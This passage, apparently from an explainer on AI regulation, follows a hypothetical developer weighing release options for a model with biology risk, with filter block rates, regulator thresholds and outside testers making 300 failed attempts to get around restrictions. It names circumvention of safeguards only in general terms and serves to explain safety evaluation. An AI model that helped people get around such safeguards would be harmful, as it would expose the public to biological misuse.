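The company can't publish the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards. It can't offer the model as an online service either, because its filters block only 90% of attempts. Adding identity checks for people who ask detailed questions about biology raises the share blocked to 97%. This satisfies the home regulator, but the second country's risk estimate is still almost twice the ceiling. Under the treaty, the higher estimate applies until a panel has reviewed it, so the company has to wait or improve its safeguards.

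The developer decides to offer detailed help with biology only to approved laboratories. Outside testers then make 300 independent attempts to get around the restrictions, and all fail. This supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the restrictions block at least 99% of such attempts. Both regulators approve an online release, although they have not settled whether there are two groups or six.
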